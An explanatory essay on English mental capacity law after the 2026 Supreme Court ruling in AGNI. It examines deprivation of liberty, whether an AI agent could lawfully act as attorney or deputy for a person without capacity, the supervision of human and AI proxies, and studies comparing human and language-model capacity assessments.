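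In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), which lawyers call *AGNI*, the UK Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West*. All seven justices agreed that there is no acid test for deprivation of liberty. A court must look at the person's actual situation, including the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions, how staff apply them, and how normal the setting is. A person who lacks capacity to decide about residence and care may still consent, for the purposes of Article 5, by showing that they accept the situation.

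Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) quotes the court's threshold. The person must be "conscious of their environment" and have "a basic understanding of their living circumstances", so that they can express a view, and they must show acceptance. Suppose Mrs Pryce moved into a care home with a locked front door. She would have to know roughly where she was and that she lived there, and show that she was content. She would not have to understand the risks of living alone, which the functional test would require.

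Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that a person could show consent without words, and that a tacit but positive sign of contentment may be enough. Acquiescence counts for less if the person is taking sedatives that could suppress an objection. If there is serious doubt about the person's attitude, nobody may infer consent.

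The ruling concerns deprivation of liberty. It does not amend section 4 or lower the test for capacity. If Mrs Pryce lacked capacity to decide where to live, someone would still have to decide whether the care home was in her best interests, however content she seemed. In the Oxfordshire case, Owens considered consent and best interests separately. She first asked whether P was consenting to her placement, and could not infer consent because there was considerable doubt. Reeds Solicitors' *The First Reported Judgment After the Supreme Court’s Decision in AGNI* confirms that she held P to be deprived of her liberty there. Owens then turned to where P should live, and considered the same muddled statements again under section 4(6).

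### The charities' objection

Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society intervened to oppose the change, arguing that it is often very hard to tell whether a disabled person agrees with their care or has only stopped resisting it. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that the justices accepted this difficulty but thought it would be arbitrary to disregard what everyone says because some people are hard to understand. They also held that wanting to guarantee safeguards did not justify stretching the meaning of Article 5, since other laws protect people in care.

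In a joint statement after the ruling, the charities said that losing independent checks, advocacy and automatic legal aid would make it easier for abuse to go unnoticed "behind closed doors". Wells (2026) writes in *The Discipline of Reasons* that the court arguably permitted a violation of Magna Carta's guarantee against unlawful detention. Nobody can appeal to the European Court of Human Rights, because the case decided no individual's rights.

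The court's point about respect is a good one, because it would be strange to tell a woman who likes her home that her opinion of it has no legal relevance. But people will sometimes mistake resignation for contentment, and under the new approach a person misjudged in this way also loses the independent assessor who might have noticed the mistake. *Unlawful deprivation of liberty and the retrospective effect of AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) describes hearings after which people lost their formal authorisations while their care stayed the same.

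### How judges have applied the ruling

Most decisions since June depend on their own facts and bind nobody else. In a case about TW, a woman in a care home, Judge Tindal arranged several of them along a spectrum. People who are happy in a foster placement or special school, and are not deprived of their liberty, are at one end. People who strongly object, such as a teenager in a secure unit, are at the other. Those who object occasionally, or who neither clearly object nor clearly consent, are in between. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) quotes the case at length.

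*Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* (2026) concerns AR, a 25-year-old man with a learning disability and autism. The restrictions on him include one-to-one support day and night, two members of staff on every outing, locked doors and a locked garden gate. Judge Burrows nevertheless held that AR was not confined, because he would need close supervision wherever he lived. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) reproduces Burrows's warning that comparing a placement with a prison cell could make a highly restrictive regime look acceptable because its windows have no bars.

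He reached the same result for twin sisters, PK and MK, who appeared not to object to their home and had each other for company. Their barrister argued that they still needed a safeguard independent of the council, which both imposes the restrictions and reviews them. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports that Burrows rejected this argument because the Care Act 2014 already provides for reviews, advocates and inquiries into suspected abuse. The charities doubt that those protections work as well as the ones the sisters lost, and the judgment could not settle whether they do.

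Clear objections have carried a lot of weight. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) reports that Judge Hilder saw nothing marginal about a woman who was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do". But it is hard to know how consistent judges are. Celia Kitzinger has watched 18 contested hearings about deprivation of liberty, and none had led to a published judgment when she wrote *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026). Some of the conclusions surprised her. She also reports that when everyone agrees, judges may deal with the matter almost in passing.

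The most careful reading of a person's wishes so far came in November, in the case of AB, a pregnant 17-year-old with a severe learning disability. Everyone agreed that a caesarean was in her best interests. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) quotes the judge, Victoria Butler-Cole, who did not want to call AB's wishes unknown because that might suggest AB could not have any. AB usually shows what she wants by reacting to what is happening, rather than by discussing it beforehand. She had not objected to the operation, but because she barely understood what it would involve, Butler-Cole refused to treat this as a preference for it.

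### An agent with instructions on file

Under section 4(6), Mrs Pryce's present feelings count even though she no longer has capacity, so an AI proxy (an agent that makes or carries out decisions for someone who can't make them) cannot rely only on stored instructions. Her agent has her note, and the simplest thing it could do is renew her choir membership every term because she told it to. That would adopt Dworkin's position, probably without anyone having chosen it.

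The agent may not notice those feelings. Mrs Pryce cried in her hallway, but the agent only received a message from the taxi firm that the passenger did not travel. Asking her on Monday whether she wants to go on Thursday would also tell it little if, like AB, she reacts to things as they happen. Somebody has to be with her when the taxi comes and have a way to tell the agent what they saw. People can make the same mistake. In TW's case, the council's very experienced assessor had been unable to engage with TW and concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. The council stopped defending that conclusion after its social worker suggested that the assessor had not understood the full picture.

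Silence is even easier to misread. Six months without a complaint to the agent about the choir doesn't show that nobody objects to it. The government's guidance on the ruling, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, warns that compliance does not automatically mean consent. It tells staff to watch for fear of the consequences, perceived pressure and a wish not to be a burden. Any of these could explain Mrs Pryce's habit of saying yes.

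A developer also should not treat *AGNI* as setting a lower standard for consent in general. If Mrs Pryce smiles when the agent suggests giving her daughter £5,000, she has not legally consented to the gift.

An objection doesn't settle the matter either, since she may also cry on the way to the dentist and her daughter may rightly take her anyway. A reasonable rule is that when someone reports distress or refusal, the agent stops relying on the stored instruction and passes the decision to her daughter, along with both the note and the report. If stopping the arrangement might do harm, as with a prescription, the agent should keep it going while it contacts the daughter.

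The rule matters more if the agent controls anything physical. The Supreme Court included electronic monitoring among the measures that carers can overuse or misuse, and P's placement in Oxfordshire had sensors on its doors. If Mrs Pryce's agent locked her front door at dusk, a judge would count the lock as a restriction on her. The guidance treats attempts to leave as objections, so a log showing that she tried the handle every afternoon would be evidence that she objects. The agent would have to send that log to someone who could reconsider the lock.

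Mrs Pryce's daughter comes round on the third Thursday and sends the taxi away. She plays a recording of last year's concert, and Mrs Pryce sings the alto line almost to the end. The daughter does not renew the membership for now. The agent should keep the old note and add a dated record of what happened, because Mrs Pryce may feel differently in the spring.

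## Could an AI agent lawfully hold the power to decide, and who would supervise it?

Mrs Pryce's daughter could make the decision about the choir because she holds the lasting power of attorney. If Mrs Pryce had named her AI agent on the form instead, the appointment would have had no legal effect. Under section 10 of the Act, an attorney must be an individual aged 18 or over or, if the power covers only property and money, a trust corporation (a company that qualifies to act as a trustee). Section 19 sets the same limits on deputies.

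### Why software does not qualify

In a statute, an "individual" is a human being, and the appointment forms are written for human beings too. An attorney signs a statement that they understand their duties under the five principles and the best-interests checklist, and a deputy must consent to being appointed. The agent could complete both forms, but doing so would not make it owe anyone anything, and it has no money of its own to compensate Mrs Pryce.

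The company that runs the agent could act as her attorney for decisions about money if it met the rules for trust corporations, and it could use the agent as its internal system. The company would then hold the power and be responsible for how it was used. It could not be her attorney for health and welfare, because Parliament excluded all companies from that role. A company has legal status and still doesn't qualify, so software's lack of legal status is only part of what rules it out for those decisions.

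Section 5 gives nobody a power to decide. It is a defence against liability for any "person" who acts in connection with someone's care, and that person does not have to be appointed. The Interpretation Act 1978 extends "person" in statutes to companies and other bodies, but software is not a body of any kind. An agent would not need the defence either, because nobody can sue it for reordering the wrong tablets. Someone might sue the daughter who told it to, or the company that runs it, and each would need a reasonable belief of their own to rely on the defence. A company can hold such a belief only through its staff, who may never have heard of Mrs Pryce.

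Most of what the agent does for her involves money, and section 5 hardly helps anyone with that. In 2025 the Public Guardian's office received over 12,500 deputyship orders about property and 174 about welfare. In the Court of Appeal's *Re HB (Appointment of Personal Welfare Deputy)* (2026), Sir Stephen Cobb, who decided Stitch's case and is now President of the Court of Protection, attributed the difference to section 5's limited use in money matters.

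### Would legal personality change the answer?

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) considers whether AI systems should have legal personality, the status that lets a company own property, make contracts and be sued for its debts. The commission published it to start a discussion and made no proposals for reform. It was worried about cases where an autonomous system causes harm but "no natural or legal person is liable", as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*.

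Legal personality might fill some of those gaps. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the commission called it a "perhaps radical" option that may become more relevant as AI advances, and noted that the law would need some way to punish an AI system that committed a crime. MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the commission thought current systems were not complex enough to warrant the status. Agents can do far more at the end of 2026, so that objection is now weaker.

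Even so, legal personality alone would not let the agent become Mrs Pryce's attorney. The agent would be a new kind of legal person, neither an individual nor a trust corporation, so Parliament would still have to amend sections 10 and 19. Legal personality could also leave her worse off. If the agent emptied her account by mistake, the provider might tell her to sue the agent, which would have only the money the provider had given it.

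### The authority she gave while she was well

Mrs Pryce set up the AI agent two years before she lost capacity, and it has acted on her instructions since. The law of agency governs what one person may do in another's name. Ordinarily, an agent can do only what the principal (the person the agent acts for) could do, so the agent's authority ends when the principal loses capacity. The software isn't an agent in this sense, because an agent has to be a person, but its permission to spend her money raises the same problem.

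If an agent keeps acting after the principal loses mental capacity, either of them may have to bear the loss. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), Mr Nunn had allowed his wife to buy goods on his credit. He then became insane, and a tradesman who did not know this kept supplying her. Nunn refused to pay when he recovered, but the Court of Appeal held him liable because he had led the tradesman to believe that she had authority and had never told him otherwise. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), a firm of solicitors kept defending a case without knowing that their client had become insane, and they had to pay the other side's costs. By acting, they had implied that they still had his authority, and their good faith was no defence.

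The Court of Appeal qualified this in *Blankley* (2015). A woman with a brain injury had signed a no-win, no-fee agreement with her solicitors and later lost capacity. The hospital trust that had to pay her legal costs argued that this ended the agreement. The court held that the agreement survived, although her solicitors needed someone else to give them instructions.

If a court applied these cases to Mrs Pryce, a taxi firm that knew nothing of her condition could probably still charge for the journeys her agent booked, and her subscription to the agent might well continue. But she could no longer give the agent valid instructions, and a provider that kept presenting itself to banks and shops as acting for her could be liable, as Toynbee's solicitors were. The provider might also struggle to plead ignorance, since its logs record her asking every evening for a taxi to a school she left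 years ago, though it is an open question whether a company "knows" everything in its logs.

Mrs Pryce's standing mandate for the evenings is therefore legally weak if it depends on her authority alone. The lasting power of attorney solves this because it survives the loss of capacity. When she signed it, Mrs Pryce could also choose to let her daughter manage her money, with her permission, while she still had capacity. Her daughter can then adopt the evening rules as her own instructions to the agent.

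### A human attorney with an AI tool

The lawful arrangement is for the daughter to hold the power and the agent to work for her. The rule against delegation limits how much she may leave to the agent. According to the Code of Practice, attorneys may take expert advice, and may sometimes hand over specific tasks that the donor would not have expected them to do in person. They cannot usually delegate decisions that call for their discretion unless the donor authorised it in the power.

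Paying the gas bill is a task Mrs Pryce's daughter can delegate, because she can decide in advance that the agent should pay any bill from the existing supplier that is within 10% of last winter's. But if she tells it to "do whatever is best for Mum", she has handed over her discretion, even if every later choice turns out well. Moving Mrs Pryce to a two-year energy contract falls somewhere in between. The agent can compare forty tariffs and recommend one, but her daughter should choose.

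Investment managers raised the same difficulty long before AI. Some buy and sell without asking the client each time, and for years the Public Guardian's guidance advised donors to say so in the power of attorney if they wanted their attorneys to use such a service. Mrs Pryce could likewise have added a clause allowing her daughter to use an AI agent for listed purposes and up to a fixed amount. The clause could not let her daughter pass on the role of attorney, because section 10 bars a power of attorney from letting the attorney appoint a successor.

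When the daughter relies on the agent's advice, a court would examine her belief and the grounds for it, including what she had read, what she knew of the agent's past mistakes, and whether she had noticed anything odd. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades between two computer programs, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew, since the software itself had no knowledge. An English court might do the same in a contract case. But the duties in section 4 fall on the attorney, so the programmer's confidence in the product could not replace her own belief.

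In its *OPG deputy standards guidance for lay deputies*, the Office of the Public Guardian tells lay deputies to use the same care, skill and diligence as they would in managing their own affairs. This standard fits AI awkwardly, because a deputy who lets an agent run her own savings without checking its work could argue that she was only treating her mother's in the same way. She must still go through the best-interests checklist for her mother, although she has no duty to do so for herself.

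### Automated decisions and borrowed logins

Data-protection law restricts the provider as well. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automating *significant decisions*, which are those with legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Organisations now have more freedom to make these decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided they tell the person, let her make her case and contest the result, and have a human step in if she asks. If a decision relies on sensitive data such as health information, the organisation also needs the person's explicit consent or, in narrower circumstances, a basis in law or contract together with a substantial public interest.

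Suppose the provider's system infers from Mrs Pryce's messages that she has dementia and stops her spending more than £20. That is probably a significant decision based on health data, so the stricter rules would apply. She could have given explicit consent while she had capacity, but if nobody asked her then, a pop-up at eight in the evening won't obtain valid consent. A right to contest the decision is also little use to someone who cannot follow the notice, so the provider should send the notice to her daughter too.

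Human involvement takes the decision outside these rules only if it is meaningful. If the daughter approves thirty actions every Sunday night without opening any of them, her approval adds about as little scrutiny as her mother's habit of saying yes. The daughter's use of the agent at home would normally fall under the exemption for personal and household activity, but that exemption doesn't cover the provider.

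The agent also needs access to the bank and the doctor's surgery. Two years ago Mrs Pryce gave it her own bank login, so every payment still looks like hers, and nobody checking the account later could tell who made it. Once the bank has registered the power of attorney, it can give her daughter separate access, and the agent should use only what the bank permits under that access. GP surgeries also offer *proxy access*, which lets an approved relative manage appointments and prescriptions through their own account.

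The daughter's power covers only money, so it gives her no right to her mother's medical records. Relatives without a welfare power can find it very hard to get any information. Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *Pleading for information about mum’s care* (2026) describes an October hearing where a daughter asked for authority to get information from her mother's GP, hospital, care home and social services, among others. She told the court, "I don’t feel I can make a fully informed decision." The court appointed an interim welfare deputy. An AI agent could have written to those bodies repeatedly, but they would probably have refused it too.

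### The new approach to welfare deputies

In 2019 Mr Justice Hayden said that having a court-appointed welfare deputy would not usually be in a person's best interests. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Personal welfare deputies, principle and pragmatism* calls his approach purist. He gave great weight to the fact that Parliament had designed section 5 so that no one person would hold the authority to decide.

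HB's parents encountered this view when they applied to become his deputies. He is 22 and non-verbal, with autism, epilepsy and a severe learning disability, and they had moved house twice to stay near him. The first judge thought no parents could have done more, but refused their application. Among other things, he pointed out that a care worker choosing between HB's big coat and his light jacket could not be expected to ring his parents first.

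The Court of Appeal allowed their appeal in July 2026. According to 39 Essex Chambers, Cobb said the features that may justify an appointment include a special relationship between the applicant and the person, public bodies' failure to consult the family, and a series of decisions, some of which may need to be quick, perhaps during a move from children's to adults' services. But Cobb cautioned against using deputies simply to overcome officials' reluctance to share information, because the Act already lets officials share it where that is necessary for proper consultation and in the person's best interests. The October appointment shows how hard it is to follow that caution when a relative is making no progress with officials.

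HB's parents succeeded largely because they had learned to read his cues over years of living with him and watching him. An AI agent may seem suited to making a stream of decisions that need prompt answers, but it has only records such as Mrs Pryce's taxi bookings, which did not explain her missed rehearsals.

Even a welfare deputy cannot refuse life-sustaining treatment for the person. Like a court, a deputy can choose only among the available options. Cobb also noted that welfare deputyships last more than seven years on average, and that many probably continue without anyone asking whether they are still needed. The Public Guardian supports time limits, which is another reason for an agent's mandate to expire unless someone renews it.

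### Who checks on a human proxy?

The law supervises deputies much more closely than attorneys, because a judge chose the deputy and the person herself chose the attorney.

| Safeguard | Attorney | Deputy | AI agent that either of them uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | None, unless the court orders them | Every year | Only what the human reports about it |
| Financial security | None | A bond for money matters, except for public authorities | Whatever insurance the provider has |
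| Official visits | Usually only after a concern | Periodic | None |
| Removal | The court can revoke the power | The court can end or narrow the appointment | The human can switch it off |
| Prosecution under section 44 | Possible | Possible | Impossible |

A security bond is insurance against a deputy losing or stealing the person's money. If that happens, the court can call in the bond, and the insurer pays. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG Deputy Standards* (2023) also required deputies to visit the person at least once a year, explain significant financial decisions, keep the person's money separate from their own and declare conflicts of interest. New guidance and standards for deputies followed in late 2026, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *December 2026 39 Essex Chambers Mental Capacity Report now out* (2026).

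An agent could do much of the work in the 2023 standards better than most relatives, such as paying debts on time, checking benefits every year and keeping every receipt. But it could not make the visit to the person that the standards also call for.

After investigating a complaint, the Public Guardian can ask the court to remove an attorney or deputy. But in *Re HB*, Cobb described the office's supervision of deputies as "necessarily limited in scope and largely reactive in nature", because it relies on visits and the deputy's own reports. This weakness would be worse with an AI agent. Mrs Pryce might not notice a wrong payment, and a neat monthly summary might reassure her daughter, so nobody would complain.

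If an NHS body or council proposes serious medical treatment or a long stay in a hospital or care home for someone with no suitable relative or friend to consult, it must normally instruct an independent advocate, who can question the decision. This duty does not cover spending, so if an AI agent managed that person's money badly, there would be no advocate to notice.

Section 44 makes it a crime for an attorney, a deputy or anyone caring for a person without capacity to ill-treat or wilfully neglect that person, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The threat of prison cannot deter software, but it could still deter the human who uses it. A carer who left an agent to arrange Mrs Pryce's meals, saw the warnings that no food had arrived and ignored them might commit the offence.

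### When one company acts for many people

The closest precedent for an AI provider acting as proxy is *Re AB (Enable & Thrive Ltd)* (2026), which did not involve AI. Enable & Thrive, a trust corporation with no professional regulator, asked to become a property deputy. Senior Judge Hilder had ruled in 2018 on what companies must promise before such an appointment, and Enable & Thrive could not make the promise concerning regulation by the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

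Hilder accepted that regulation guarantees nothing and usually takes effect after the harm. But it sets standards, and the possibility of sanctions encourages people to meet them. In a passage that 39 Essex Chambers reproduce, she contrasted a relative, who usually acts for one person without pay, with a company that charges fees and seeks many appointments, "thereby aggregating a large risk". The company's clients also could not complain about it to the regulator or the Legal Ombudsman, or claim on the solicitors' compensation fund.

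There were still good reasons to appoint Enable & Thrive. Thousands of relatives act as deputies with no regulator, and people of modest means need affordable help. One of the company's directors was a practising solicitor, who could lose her career if it misbehaved. After "cautious consideration", Hilder held that the company was suitable as long as someone regulated remained a director. It had to name that director, list only its solicitor directors on any client account, meet the standards for professional deputies, carry insurance and report any changes to the Public Guardian.

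New Law Journal's *Policing the safeguards when appointing trust corporations* says corporate deputies are attractive because they never fall ill, go on holiday or retire. AI providers could make the same case, and could presumably also hire a solicitor as a director. But a solicitor who can get to know the affairs of a few dozen clients would have to rely on summary statistics if she had 100,000.

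A provider can avoid these requirements by never applying to be a deputy. If 100,000 attorneys each subscribe to the same agent, each holds the power for one person, and no court has any reason to ask the provider for undertakings, insurance or a named director. The risk that troubled Hilder still builds up, but no judge has examined the product.

### When one model makes the same mistake for everyone

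If the agent mishandles a payment for 1% of those 100,000 people each month, and the mistakes are independent, the monthly total will average 1,000 and rarely fall outside 900 to 1,100. But these people all rely on the same model, so one flaw can affect many of them at once. For *n* people, each with a probability *p* of a mistake and a correlation *ρ* between any two people's mistakes, the variance in the total is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. A correlation of only 0.01 leaves the average at 1,000 but raises the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, from about 31 to almost 1,000. Several months with few mistakes could then precede one with thousands.

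That is bad for anyone insuring against the losses. If every user had £11,000 in savings, as Mrs Pryce does, a flaw that exposed all of their accounts would put £1.1 billion at risk. Fraudsters would also look for such a flaw, because a message that works on one copy of the agent may well work on all of them, whereas a caller who talks one daughter into a payment has to start again with the next.

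Human mistakes are not independent either. The Code of Practice has set out the capacity questions in the wrong order, and thousands of assessors must have learned them that way. When many people use the same model, its provider can at least correct an error for all of them at once. The Public Guardian cannot test 100,000 family members before they start making decisions, but it could require a provider to run its agent through a few hundred test cases before each update, release the update to a small group first, and report patterns of error across all its users. A second model could also check large payments, though it would help less if its training data were much the same.

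### Whose side is the provider on?

Deputies have *fiduciary* duties, so they must not exploit their position or let their own interests conflict with their duties. Mrs Pryce's daughter has similar duties as her attorney. The agent's provider may have only a contract with the daughter, and its interests can differ from Mrs Pryce's. If an energy company pays the provider for each new customer, the agent may put that company first among the forty tariffs. This bias can be hard to spot because a slanted comparison can look the same as an honest one.

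In *Re ACC* (2020), the Court of Protection dealt with a similar conflict of interest, which arises when solicitors who act as deputies want to give legal work to their own firms. The Office of the Public Guardian's *ACC and Others* (2026) explains what it expects of deputies after that decision. Under the ruling, such a deputy should obtain three quotations, including one from their own firm, choose according to the person's best interests, and seek the court's permission first if the work will cost more than £2,000 plus VAT.

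Most of this would transfer easily. The agent could show at least two offers from companies that pay the provider nothing, state any commission next to the price, and refer larger purchases to Mrs Pryce's daughter, who should check some of the comparisons herself on another site. The agent also looks for subscriptions that Mrs Pryce no longer uses, but the provider has no commercial reason to let it recommend cancelling the subscription to the agent itself, so her daughter will have to review that one without its help.

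## How reliable are capacity assessments made by people and by AI?

What Mrs Pryce's daughter and the agent may do often depends on whether Mrs Pryce has capacity for the decision at hand, so it matters how accurately anyone can assess this. Researchers usually study this by having several people assess the same patient and measuring how often they agree. Agreement doesn't prove that the assessors are right. Two psychiatrists agreed about C, the woman who refused dialysis, but the judge did not accept their conclusion. But if assessors disagree about the same patient and the same decision, at least one of them is wrong.

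### Five doctors watching the same interviews

Marson and colleagues (1997), in *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, filmed 45 older people answering a standard set of questions about consenting to treatment. Sixteen were healthy and 29 had mild Alzheimer's. Five doctors with experience of assessing dementia patients watched the films without knowing who had the disease, and judged whether each person was competent to consent. Their agreement was 98% for the healthy people but only 56% for the patients.

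Even 56% overstates how well the doctors agreed, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Researchers therefore report *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If *a* is the share of cases on which assessors agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then *κ* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if two assessors each find that half the patients lack capacity, they would agree on 50% by chance, so actual agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. By a common convention, a kappa above 0.6 is substantial agreement. The five doctors' kappa for the patients with Alzheimer's was 0.14.

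The doctors had all seen the same answers, so they must have judged them differently. In a later study, *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (Marson and colleagues, 2000), doctors applied specific legal standards, such as whether the patient understood the treatment or could give rational reasons for a choice. Kappa rose to 0.48, which is still only moderate but suggests that much of the original disagreement was about what competence means. The Act gives assessors a single definition, which should help, although they can still disagree about what counts as using or weighing information.

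### What a structured interview adds

Appelbaum and Grisso developed a structured interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). According to Owen and colleagues (2013), the four abilities it assesses came from an analysis of American case law.

The interviewer tells the patient about her illness and the proposed treatment, then asks her to explain them in her own words. The interviewer also asks whether she accepts that the information applies to her, which option she prefers, and how she compared the options and their effects on her daily life. Her answers earn up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. The tool has no pass mark or overall total, because a patient with full marks for three abilities and none for the fourth may still be unable to make the decision. The interviewer has to judge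 her capacity using the four scores.

*Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric inpatients* (Cairns et al., 2005) tested how closely assessors agree. Two researchers separately interviewed 55 patients on acute psychiatric wards, usually a few days apart, and judged whether each had capacity. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82, even though some patients may have changed between the interviews. Agreement was also excellent when people judged the same interview from a transcript.

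The tool probably doesn't explain all of the difference between 0.14 and 0.82. Marson's patients all had mild Alzheimer's, so many were presumably borderline cases, while a psychiatric ward is likely to have more people who clearly have capacity or clearly lack it. The researchers also left out a few patients who were too disturbed to take part. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, a review of 37 papers, found high agreement across studies that used 29 different assessment tools and defined capacity in many ways. A median of 29% of patients in those studies lacked capacity.

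People can also disagree about what score is high enough. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* used a similar tool with 37 patients whom researchers might ask to join a study. When the researchers set the thresholds from healthy people's scores, 31 patients fell short on at least one ability. When experts set the thresholds, 23 did, so the results for eight patients depended on which thresholds were used.

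There is little new research on human assessors. In 2025, five doctors on an American panel reached a kappa of 0.77 on 44 written questions about patient autonomy, but only six of the questions concerned capacity to consent, and none involved meeting a patient. Courts deal with doubtful assessments by hearing more evidence. Mosby's *DA (Whether to replace a Single Joint Expert), Re* summarises a 2026 case about whether a wealthy, elderly man had capacity. Several parties wanted to replace the expert whom everyone had jointly instructed. The judge kept that expert but allowed the parties a further report, which nobody will commission for an everyday decision such as whether Mrs Pryce books a taxi.

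### Language models and written cases

Very little research has examined AI as an assessor of capacity. No published study seems to have had a language model interview someone about a specific decision and then compared its finding with a careful human assessment. The closest studies gave models written cases.

The largest study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026), covered 234 adults whom civil courts in Türkiye had sent to a hospital between 2018 and 2024. A board of three specialists had examined each person and recommended full guardianship, one of three other legal measures, or no measure. The researchers summarised each file, removed the board's conclusion, and gave the summary and the relevant law to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

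The models' agreement with the boards ranged from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.73. Gemini was the most accurate, matching the board in 86.3% of cases. But the boards had recommended full guardianship in 65.8% of cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have matched them about two-thirds of the time.

In 27 cases, the board had chosen a measure for people who cannot manage because of old age, disability or serious illness, and who may themselves ask for a guardian. The models identified only about 30% of these cases, and most often recommended full guardianship instead. The researchers' summaries were partly responsible, because they did not record whether the person had asked for a guardian, which defines the category. The researchers also think the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. That would be a serious fault in an assessor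 for Mrs Pryce, who on the same afternoon could choose an attorney but could not make a £5,000 gift.

Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about the Act. The models chose a legal status for the whole person, whereas capacity in English law is specific to each decision. They also read human experts' findings, including statements that a patient had difficulty following the interview or had poor insight and judgment, so someone had already done the hard part of talking to the patient. The models available at the end of 2026 would probably do better on such summaries, but they would still be relying on the experts' findings.

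The American panel was part of a smaller study, *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025). In one of its cases, a distressed 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses to go to hospital, and the ambulance crew must decide whether to take him anyway. Three models from 2024 at first agreed poorly with the doctors' majority view, with kappas between 0 and 0.32. After the researchers reworked the prompts, the kappas rose to between 0.73 and 0.82.

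That improvement probably overstates how well the models would do on new cases, because the researchers tuned the prompts on the same 44 questions. One change also gave away much of the answer by raising an issue that a capacity assessor has to think of without a hint. Gemini originally answered that a surgeon could operate on a nine-year-old's broken elbow because it was in her best interests. The researchers then reworded the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini's next answer cited her parents' lack of consent.

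Some writers are still optimistic. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence* accepts that assessing capacity may seem unsuited to computers, because capacity has no universal objective standard and decisions are highly personal, but argues that language models can consider billions of variables at once and are constantly improving. More variables would not have settled the disagreement among Marson's doctors, though, because they already had the same information.

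Consistency is a better argument for AI. Aydogan and colleagues gave the models all 234 cases again about a month after the first test, and the models repeated 94% to 97% of their answers. So two people with similar problems would probably get similar results from one model, which they could not have expected from Marson's doctors. But one model's mistake would affect nearly everyone in the same position, as with an agent's payments.

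### When AI writes the record

AI already affects assessments in England through paperwork. For *Scribe and Prejudice?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish local authorities between spring and autumn 2025. The institute looked at how staff use AI transcription in practice (CASCAIDr, 2026). Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that many interviewees were enthusiastic because the tools saved time, but that the institute considered councils' evaluation "limited and light-touch". Parker (2026), writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice*, thinks the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care if they are properly regulated and tested.

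The tool that invented suicidal thoughts did so while writing a summary, and the social worker noticed. Others the institute interviewed knew less about what could go wrong, and they differed in how reliable they thought the tools were and how they saw their own role in checking them.

Summaries are risky for capacity assessments because they can be accurate and still leave out important evidence. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* compares a medical note-taking tool to another clinician in the room rather than a stenographer, because its notes reflect selections and assumptions. When Mrs Pryce's solicitor tested whether she could make the gift, the most important thing she said was that £5,000 was not much out of £60,000. A summary might say that she "considered the gift affordable in view of her savings", which would leave out the £60,000 figure, the evidence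 that she could not retain her balance. Nobody could then recover what she said unless the recording had been kept.

In March 2026, 39 Essex Chambers objected to AI completing capacity and best-interests assessments, even if a human reviews the result, but not to AI transcribing interviews. Its barristers also warned that, until judges rule on whether it is acceptable, relying on AI for material that goes to court carries significant legal risks, especially if its use is not disclosed. The warning applied particularly to the COP3, the form on which an assessor reports a person's capacity to the Court of Protection.

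A family court judge gave a partial answer later in the year. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes *Cornwall County Council v M*, a case about the care of three children. An independent social worker had written five assessments of their parents and relatives. She said she had made limited use of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, had not used it for her professional analysis, and had reviewed her reports. But some of the later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafts, including that one version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination".

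The judge saw no significant problem with using Copilot for transcription, spelling and grammar. He thought that an expert's duty to disclose help from third parties could extend to help from AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports a similar instruction from a judge, which follows a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body on civil courts. The December 2026 Mental Capacity Report from 39 Essex Chambers also includes a case that Mental Capacity Law and Policy calls "a salutary tale of the expert and AI", very probably the Cornwall case.

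The case supports the barristers' doubts about human review, although it wasn't about capacity. The social worker's expert opinion would normally carry considerable weight in court, and she had taken full responsibility for the reports. Anyone who had read those pages carefully would have removed the stray text, so other parts may also have gone unchecked.

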